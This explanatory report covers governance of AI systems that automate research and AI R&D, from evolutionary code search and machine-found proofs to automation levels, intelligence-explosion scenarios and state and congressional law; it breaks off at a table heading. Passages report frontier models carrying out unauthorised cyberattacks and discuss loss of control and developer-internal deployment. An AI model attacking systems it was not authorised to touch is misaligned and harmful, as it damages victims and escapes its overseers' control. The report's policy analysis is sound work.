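# Governing AI systems that can do research and solve technical problems on their own

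## What research-capable AI systems do, and how far they work alone

A research-capable AI system can take a technical problem from statement to tested solution with little human help. Most such systems combine a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to write text and code, with software that lets it run code, read the results and try again. Engineers call this combination an agent. In 2026 an AI model disproved a mathematical conjecture that had been open since 1946, and agents took over much of the engineering at some of the companies that build them.

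Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many existing AI rules deal with misinformation, jobs and privacy, where the harm comes from using AI on people. Research-capable systems may fit that pattern poorly, because a developer can use them on its own problems long before customers see them. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed measures ranging from disclosure requirements to bans. How well any of these would work depends on what the systems can do and how much of the work people still do.

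How much people have to do depends on the kind of work. When a program can score every attempt, an AI system can search for a better algorithm without anyone judging each one. Open-ended mathematics, science and engineering have no such score, so a person has to judge whether the answer is good. AI R&D, the research and engineering that developers do to build and improve AI systems, includes both kinds of work.

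### Search with an automatic score

The standard example of automatically scored search is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. A person sets it up, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, with written instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that gives each candidate a score. Suppose the task is to schedule jobs in a data centre. The starting program might hand each job to the first free machine, and the evaluator might replay a day of real jobs and count the idle machines. Then the loop begins:

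1. AlphaEvolve draws some of the better programs from its database and builds prompts around them.
2. Language models write changes to the code.
3. The computer compiles and runs each new version, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The highest-scoring correct programs go into the database, the rest drop out, and the loop starts again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's search to natural selection, with the language model as the source of mutations and the evaluator as the test of fitness. A search that kept only the top scorers would tend to keep refining one idea, so AlphaEvolve also maintains a variety of programs. It can run several separate populations in parallel, or group programs by traits such as length and complexity and keep the best in each group.

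The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve results in data-centre scheduling, hardware circuit design, compiler output and the low-level routines that multiply matrices, the operation AI chips spend most of their time on. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to establish new limits on how closely any fast algorithm can approach the best answer to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem. The 2026 encryption project applied the same loop to software that runs on Google's own AI chips and computes on data without decrypting it.

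Other groups copied the method quickly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks and did well with models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders could not rerun AlphaEvolve under the same budget, so the comparison relies on figures its developers published. Even so, a rule that covered only the largest companies would probably miss some of this work.

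The evaluator judges AlphaEvolve's solutions, so nobody has to rely on the language model's own assessment of them. AlphaEvolve searches alone, but people have to know what to ask for and how to recognise it, and their work went into the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which hidden constraints and scoring rules would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

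### Open-ended mathematics, science and engineering

A mathematical proof has no running score, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by specialists. Researchers sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning. After expert review, OpenAI judged at least five of the ten attempts likely correct, but one that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

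A result from May 2026 has stronger support. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among *n* points on a flat plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for one fixed δ, which the mathematician Will Sawin later put at 0.014. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recounts, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, and nine researchers, including Tim Gowers and Noga Alon, signed a 19-page companion paper.

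A larger batch of results followed around the start of August, when OpenAI claimed in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an internal version of Astra, the model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra, had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translated the proofs into Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check each step.

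A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof establishes its formal statement. It doesn't show whether the statement captures the problem mathematicians had in mind, or whether the idea is new. Experts who read the nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results took ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had at first said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. The files released with the results listed them as "agent-reviewed", with peer review still to begin.

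Finding the solutions cost little. OpenAI said that generating the model's text cost roughly $2,000 in total, though the programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the figure as $2,000 per problem. Willison also noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent similar sums on without success. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how reliable the system is. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported cryptographic weaknesses that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found for about $100,000. People still chose the target and pushed for better results, and the prompts included a reminder that the staff did not want "low hanging fruit".

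Writing a research paper requires more of an agent than writing a proof, since the agent has to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called shadow evaluation. An agent worked on the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the paper then graded what the agent wrote.

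An alternative is to send AI-generated papers to anonymous reviewers, and some have been accepted. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

Kirgis and colleagues ran the test on two papers. One concerned the "personas" that language models adopt and how far developers can control them; the other called for a tool to detect when tabular data has drifted from the data a model was trained on. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and access to the open web. The agents did all the engineering, which included debugging crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished documents. Nine of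 the eleven collaborators who had predicted how the agents would fail had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, so they were too pessimistic on this point.

The research itself was bad. The original authors gave the papers a two and a one on a scale of one to six. Both agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to those the human authors first tried, but they tested these on small, hand-made datasets, abandoned them and reported the failures as findings. The agent working on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their model budget. Their AI review tool rejected every draft through about fifteen rounds, often for the faults the human graders later named, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

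Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and got nearly the same failures, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain them. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them.

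Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has found similar results in its own tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported how models performed on tasks the institute's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65 per cent on the scoring rubric. At that level, they produce a lot of usable work but still need supervision.

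### AI research done by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Much of this work can be scored automatically, and agents already beat people on some narrow tasks of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and exceeded the human baseline. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier development consists of improving a known metric, and how much depends on the judgement that the two rejected papers lacked. If it is mostly improving metrics, the failures matter less than they appear to.

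*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by researchers at Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks in AI R&D and gives a scale for rating each one, to describe the human share more exactly. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks American occupations into tasks. Anthropic has since adopted the scale and labels its steps AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
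|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| AL3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result |
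| AL5 | The whole task, end to end | Little or nothing |

Anthropic applied the scale to itself in September 2026. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that its model Claude worked at AL4 on 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, none of it had reached AL5, where a system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no person involved.

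The method behind those percentages calls for some caution. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. Anthropic therefore used its own product to rate that product, on a scale whose inventors call their ratings "quite subjective". The jump from 1 to 26 per cent is too large to be only noise in the ratings, but the exact figure deserves less weight than the direction of change.

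### Recursion, weak and strong

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. Anthropic uses the term only when a model builds its successor fully autonomously. Others use it more loosely, for any case where a company's AI tools help make better AI tools, which now happens at every frontier developer.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, distinguished weak recursion from strong recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, ironworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor, which has never happened as far as Ball knows. He sees ample evidence of weak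 recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had just found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Ball responded that he suspects human researchers very often specified those tasks.

"Weak" is a slightly unlucky word, and Ball concedes as much. He expects that weak recursion alone could bring faster progress over the coming year than anyone has yet seen, and could make the leading systems considerably more dangerous. Anthropic has sketched the same possibility. As The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relates, one of the company's three imagined futures has people still setting the direction of research while firms of 100 do the work of 100,000. Strong recursion arrives only in another of the three, where AI systems design their own successors.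 (In the remaining one, the trend stalls.)

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it by its mechanism, in which AI develops more advanced AI, which develops still more advanced AI, faster and better each time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it by its result, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The second definition is easier to use in policy because a government could in principle observe such an acceleration.

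In one proposed feedback loop, AI systems that get better and faster at AI R&D add to the research workforce, since a developer can run many copies at once. That larger workforce then produces better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Whether the loop would keep accelerating is disputed, and diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power might stop it.

Progress could speed up sharply before AI systems cross Ball's line, while people still choose the projects and approve the results, because the loop behind the explosion requires only that AI systems do a growing share of the work. Someone who mainly fears losing human direction will therefore want rules that control the step from AL4 to AL5. For someone worried about speed, a rise in AL4 work from 26 per cent to most of the total would already be a reason to act, even if a person approved every result.

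### Why use inside the company matters

Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. The model that disproved the Erdős conjecture was unreleased at the time. OpenAI announced the ten August results about a month before anyone outside the company could use the finished Astra. Raj reported that in August Anthropic had around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

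This internal use is the main purpose of AI systems that do AI R&D. Chan and colleagues note that a company can use a better model to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. The developer could repeat this cycle of model development entirely on its own machines, without the sales, outside users or public launches that trigger many legal duties.

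Outsiders see little of automated AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public information about it as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page system card for GPT-5.6, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, does not mention this. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its study, but Anthropic redacted much of the data before publication, so critics could not check how solid the finding was.

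### Three groups of measures

Chan and colleagues list what governments might do about this. Their paper is useful partly because its 22 authors include people from rival developers, among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They also include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind current AI and are among the researchers best known for worrying about it. The authors' agreement is limited, since most items on the list are things policymakers "should consider". The paper's central argument is that progress during an intelligence explosion would outrun normal lawmaking, so governments should prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in.

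The first group would let governments see how developers use AI in research. Developers would report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, such as the fraction of research contributions that come from AI systems, the pace of efficiency gains, and how spending is divided among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They would also report how they decide to expand internal use, where AI systems influence high-stakes research decisions, and what incidents occur. Governments could go further by requiring independent evaluation before a developer uses a model internally, or by placing assessors inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with inspectors at power plants. Ball opposes a ban on weak recursion but also supports embedded evaluators and audits, so agreement is broadest on this group.

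Measures to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion are more contentious. They include safety conditions for continuing to develop or deploy a system, and a cap on how much capabilities may rise within a given period. GovAI calls this cap a speed limit in its web summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* Data centres could adopt procedures for pausing particular AI R&D workloads, and some systems could run only on networks cut off from the internet. Chan and colleagues also want tools for verifying international agreements to be ready before anyone needs them, and want states to signal more clearly to each other what they would try to deter. Public money could direct research towards safety or neglected diseases. They also warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

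The remaining measures are meant to help society cope if an explosion happens anyway. Governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They would also use AI in their own work to react faster, with safeguards to keep that use lawful. Citizens and civil society would get timely access to AI systems good enough to detect and contest abuses by those in power. The measures also include defences against malicious use, such as better medical countermeasures, which take far longer to manufacture and distribute than an AI system takes to design a pathogen.

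## Why laws on misinformation, jobs and privacy may miss these systems

Some critics think legislators have been working on the wrong problem. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on international development, argued in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian that the issue with self-improving AI is neither job losses nor familiar abuses such as deepfakes, which are fake images or recordings of real people. What matters, in his view, is whether people stay in control. Put more fully, the argument that existing laws miss research-capable systems has four premises:

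1. Most AI legislation concerns deepfakes, employment decisions, personal data and consumer chatbots.
2. Laws of this kind are use-based, meaning that their duties begin when someone uses AI on a person or when its output reaches one.
3. The distinctive risks of research-capable systems can arise before release, with no user, no personal data and no identifiable victim.
4. Capability changes faster than statutes do.

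Laws on misinformation, jobs and privacy miss much of what happens inside a frontier AI developer. General law and a few newer statutes cover part of it, so the gap is smaller than those who point to it usually claim.

### What the bills are about

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so most of the evidence comes from the states. Counts of the AI laws they passed in 2025 differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 150, but it includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and it does not sort them by subject. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, gives 159.

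Other counts do identify the subjects of bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) sorted the year's bills by topic, and the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, counted deepfake bills in the next session. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, from the tracking service MultiState, covers bills that became law. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, tracked a smaller set of 210 bills that could affect companies. They left out changes to criminal law and bills on elections, where legislators often address deepfakes, so their figures understate how common deepfake bills are.

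| Count | What it covers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| NCSL | State bills, 2025 | Private-sector use 475; government 251; criminal use 195; labour and employment 119 |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 bills that could affect companies, 2025 | Automated decisions 11.7%; generative AI 10.9%; employment 9.6%; chatbots 3.8%; frontier or foundation models 2.9%; privacy 1.7% |
| *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* | 144 state laws, 2025 | Deepfakes 67; duties on private companies 28 |
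| Free State Foundation | State bills, 2026 session to March | Deepfakes 188 |
| Brennen | 109 state laws, first half of 2026 | Companion chatbots 14 |

Laws on deepfakes alone account for nearly half of those MultiState counted, so it is close to true that the laws states enacted in 2025 focus on misinformation, jobs and privacy. The bills that matter to companies are more mixed. In Gluck and colleagues' list, the categories for employment, chatbots, privacy, automated decisions and generative AI make up about 38 per cent of the bills. Roughly 30 per cent mainly concern government's own use of AI. In 2026 attention moved to chatbots. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, far more than in any other category.

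None of these counts separates out bills on AI research capability. The nearest category, frontier and foundation models, covers 2.9 per cent of the bills Gluck and colleagues studied. Another 5.4 per cent fall under "AI safety", and a bill in either group may have nothing to do with automated AI R&D. The usual claim that AI laws focus on misinformation, jobs and privacy is too strong, because much AI legislation concerns health care, schools and public agencies. It is safe to say, though, that very few bills deal with the developers of the most capable models.

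Counting bills is also a poor way to measure coverage. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and California and New York passed statutes in 2025 that apply to them directly. States also passed 67 laws about deepfakes, but that number would hardly matter if the statutes on frontier developers worked well.

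### Laws that begin with use

Of the bills that would put duties on companies, Gluck and colleagues class 42 per cent as specific to a use or context, such as health care or hiring. They explain that this approach reflects a view that AI's risks come more from how people use it than from the underlying technology. These bills therefore tend to put duties on deployers, the businesses that apply an AI system to customers, patients or workers.

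The true share of use-based bills is probably higher than 42 per cent, because Gluck and colleagues put chatbot bills in a separate group for particular technologies, even though a typical chatbot law starts to apply when somebody talks to the chatbot. Many of the newer laws also rely on disclosure. Eight of the laws and regulations in their study require a company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system or that one is making decisions about them. When a developer uses a system only internally, there may be nobody the company has to tell.

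One exception is Montana, which requires anyone who runs critical infrastructure with AI to keep a risk management policy, even if the system has not yet affected anyone. But this law still applies only once someone uses the AI in the outside world.

Suppose a developer's internal AI agent tests changes to how the company trains its models and finds an algorithm that halves the cost of training the next one. With the same budget, the company can now train a model that would have cost twice as much a week earlier. It releases nothing and tells nobody. Laws on misinformation, jobs and privacy may not cover this.

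The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a report. The law would not apply to a company whose AI system develops an algorithm, because the algorithm doesn't depict anyone and the company hasn't published it.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses an automated tool to screen people for a job or a promotion. It doesn't cover the agent's decision, which was about code. If the company later used a model to decide which engineers to promote, the law could apply there, but it would not regulate how the company trained the model.

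The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A training algorithm is a method for adjusting the numbers inside a model, so it is not personal data. The GDPR would still apply to other parts of the project if the company falls within its territorial reach. The text used to train the next model almost certainly includes information about people, and the agent's logs may record what individual employees asked it to do. The company would have duties over both, but they would be the same as before the discovery.

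California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, with further safeguards for minors. An AI agent that does research is not a companion chatbot, and the statute's definition excludes bots that a business uses only for purposes such as internal research or technical assistance.

All four laws regulate use, and each protects people from something a company does to them. This company has not yet done anything to anyone, so none of the laws covers the discovery, and better drafting would not change that.

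### Whether the risk really comes before release

The discovery in the example harms nobody by itself. A cheaper training method saves electricity and could bring useful products sooner. The risks come from what could follow. The company might use the savings to train a model that is much better at breaking into computers, and give that model wide access to the company's systems before anyone has tested it. The company might also use the new model to find the next algorithm, and then repeat the process. A rival or a foreign intelligence service might steal the method. If the agent had made a subtle mistake in the training code, the successor model could inherit it.

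Each of these could happen before a system has any customers. Their likelihood is much harder to judge, and the example doesn't establish it. The premise about victims is also too broad. The AP reported in December 2026, in a story carried by the television station WPXI, that frontier models had already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. If an agent breaks into a company's computers, that company is easy to identify as a victim, whether or not the developer has released the agent.

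General law can help in a case like that, though people who call AI unregulated tend to forget it. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into computers without authorisation. It is hard to apply when an agent attacks a machine nobody told it to attack, because prosecutors would need to find a person with the required intent. Negligence law does not require intent, but the victim would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused actual damage. Ohemeng-Boamah points out that responsibility becomes harder to trace when a system rewrites code or acts without explicit authorisation. Even so, a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to take precautions, at least until the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth.

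Fraud law can push a developer to disclose risks before anything goes wrong, because a company that sells shares to the public may not mislead investors about important risks. According to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". But investors' interests are narrower than the public's, and such a warning protects the company from lawsuits as much as it informs anyone.

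None of this would reveal the halved training cost. Trade-secret law even gives the company a reason to keep quiet, because it protects the algorithm only while the company makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Existing regulators would struggle too. Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* reported that a House task force urged sector regulators in December 2024 to use their existing powers. A banking regulator can examine how a bank uses AI, but it is less clear who would examine a training run.

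Critics usually give use-based laws too little credit for addressing harms that people are suffering now. The 67 deepfake laws respond to real abuse, and the chatbot laws followed lawsuits over teenagers' relationships with AI companions, including one teenager who killed himself. It is hard to argue that legislatures should have focused on training algorithms instead. There is also little sign that passing one kind of law prevents the other. California's governor signed the state's frontier safety law on 29 September 2025 and its companion chatbot law two weeks later.

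### The pacing problem

Lawyers call the gap between technical change and legal change the pacing problem. The law professor Gary Marchant divided it into two parts in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). The first is that legislators tend to write statutes as if technology would stay roughly the same, so the statutes become outdated. The second is that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower.

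American states introduce AI bills quickly but take longer to pass them and bring them into force. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites NCSL figures showing that bills on private-sector AI rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025. Only about 9 per cent of the bills that Gluck and colleagues followed became law. Colorado enacted a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, delayed its main compliance dates to mid-2026, and then scaled the law back that year.

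AI systems may improve a lot before a new law's requirements take effect. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires outside audits of frontier developers starting in 2028. If the audits start that January, the delay is 18 months. Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task that a system can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it would double 4.5 times in 18 months, growing about 23-fold. A system that could complete an eight-hour task when the governor signed the law would be able to complete a task of about 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks, when the first audit began.

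The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If task length doubled every seven months, the same delay would bring an increase of about six times. Danger also does not rise in proportion to task length. The Illinois delay is less serious than it sounds, because auditors in 2028 will examine the models of 2028, and a requirement to hire an auditor goes out of date more slowly than a fixed technical threshold. The main drawback is 18 months without compulsory audits, though some of that time may be needed to train auditors.

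Acting earlier has its own problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is young, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say which changes to make. By the time the effects are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is an early British Royal Commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

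AI legislators could easily make the same sort of mistake. Suppose a law applied only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. If the algorithm in the example halved the computing needed, the company could train an equally capable model and fall below the threshold. The law would then fail to cover the development that legislators should have worried about most.

Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily correct when they turned out to be wrong, and technologies that stayed flexible enough to allow this. He did not conclude that governments should wait. For AI, his advice would favour rules with a review date, or reporting duties that a regulator can adjust, over a detailed code written in one go. It also gives some support to the argument by Chan and colleagues for preparing measures before an intelligence explosion, because once one began, there might be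 almost no time between learning what the problem was and losing the chance to fix it.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with much of this. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. Hospitals, banks and factories are slow to hand over important work, particularly when mistakes could kill someone or cost a lot of money. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society has time to adjust, even if the underlying models improve quickly.

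If this is right, governments should worry less about what a model can do in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, whatever its source. Stronger defences against hacking are one example. They are wary of policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these are hard to enforce as the technology gets cheaper and leave everyone more dependent on a small number of companies.

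The agents did poor research in the shadow evaluation, which Kapoor also worked on, and this fits the essay's picture of uneven and gradual progress. Developers' use of their own systems fits that picture much less well, because they can adopt those systems with little of the delay that protects everyone else.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a better model changes little until people adopt it or what it produces. This is true of many benefits and harms. A new drug, for example, still needs trials and factories. But a cyberattack needs only an internet connection and a victim with weak defences, who does not have to adopt anything. The disagreement is mainly about how many of the serious risks are like the cyberattack. Resilience would reduce the damage in either case, and the essay supports measures that give governments better information, such as incident reporting. So someone could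 accept most of its argument and still want developers to report on how they use their models internally.

Job concerns and research concerns overlap more than the four premises suggest. AI researchers are workers, so a measure of how much of their work an AI system does also measures how exposed their jobs are. Most employment bills miss the training algorithm because they deal with how employers choose or monitor people, but a law about the automation of work itself might cover it. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to make large companies report job losses caused by AI. Applied to a frontier developer, it would produce only a little evidence about automated AI R&D, because a company that is growing fast can automate most of its research without dismissing anyone.

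### Making Congress faster

Members of Congress are themselves unsure whether they can keep up. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House discussion in April that ranged from federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots to whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt common-sense guardrails.

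Part of the difficulty is that Congress divides its work among standing committees by subject, such as commerce, the armed forces or science, and AI touches most of them. A Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group said in 2024 that AI did not fit neatly into any one committee's jurisdiction. It recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but little legislation followed. House Speaker Mike Johnson refused to reconvene the House's bipartisan AI task force. Democrats then set up their own panel in December 2025, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*.

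One way around this is a select committee, a temporary committee that a chamber creates for a particular subject, usually with members from several standing committees. A joint select committee includes members of both the House and the Senate. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI in November 2026, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported the idea of a joint committee. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* links the proposal specifically to the danger of automated AI R&D.

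Current and incoming committee chairs are less keen. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said a plan to take AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to an AP report carried by WFTV. Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics. Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health, education and labour, did not immediately endorse the plan, though he wants much tougher AI laws than most of his colleagues do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says some incoming House chairs were reportedly lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

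Committee chairs resist a new select committee partly to protect their own authority, but they also have a fair point. Existing committees have experienced staff and know the agencies they oversee. A new committee would need months to hire people and learn the subject. It might also have no power to send a bill to the floor, so its proposals would go back to the same chairs. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) notes that a chair decides which bills reach a vote. A select committee that annoyed the chairs could therefore slow legislation down.

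Democrats won control of both chambers from January in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel. The House could create one in January, when it adopts the rules for the new Congress. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer had not said where he stood. WPXI reported that week that there was no agreement on a new Senate committee or on whether federal law should displace state laws (pre-emption).

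Some Republicans have shown interest. Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, and a new House caucus on AI safety, chaired by two Democrats and one Republican, had more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to quickly tell Congress what happened when an AI system malfunctions. It cannot pass laws, but having contacts already in place might save a few weeks in an emergency.

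A commission would bring in people from outside Congress. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan one that would include committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, AI developers and representatives of the public interest. She would give it six months for a first report on four matters:

- what the federal government's role should be, including what it can do in an emergency;
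- what developers and deployers owe the public, and how to enforce it;
- how information should flow between companies, agencies and allies;
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China.

Baird's precedents are the commissions that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War and after the attacks of September 2001. Baird, who once ran the Markle Foundation, recounts that a task force there had a blueprint ready within six months of the attacks, and that the official 9/11 Commission absorbed its ideas over the following 20 months. If task length doubles every four months, as assumed for Illinois, it would grow almost threefold in six months and about ninetyfold in 26. Baird thinks Congress should require embedded reviewers and government safety review right away, without waiting for the commission she proposes.

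Congress could also let an expert agency set the detailed rules and change them without a new vote. Kornbluh would model this agency on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and give it its own source of funding. The government's existing AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, by her account, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. She admits that delegation has become less effective. The Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. It has also allowed the president to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, so a president who disliked AI regulation could replace them with people who would not regulate.

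Kornbluh proposes that Congress write specific duties and deadlines into the statute, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline. Congress did this with hazardous waste in 1984, when it wrote bans on dumping certain wastes on land that would apply unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards in time. An AI version might give the agency six months to decide how developers must test models before wide internal use. If the agency missed that deadline, wide internal use without an outside test would be banned. Companies that disliked the ban would have a reason to press the agency to finish its work. But Congress would have to write the default at the start, when it knows least, so Collingridge's dilemma applies to this plan too.

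The election result helps some of these proposals more than others. The House and Senate can create committees without the president's signature. A new agency needs a statute, which Donald Trump could veto, and he has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Most bills also need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

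## The laws that already cover frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law about frontier developers, and the European Union's AI Act also covers them. Some duties in the state laws begin while a company is still training a model or using it only internally. But these laws mostly require disclosure, and none of the three state laws gives an official the power to halt a dangerous project.

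For AI systems that do AI R&D, the most important things to know about each law are whether it covers internal use, whether it treats automated AI R&D or loss of control as a risk, and whether anyone can use it to stop development.

| Law | Main cut-offs | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Start |
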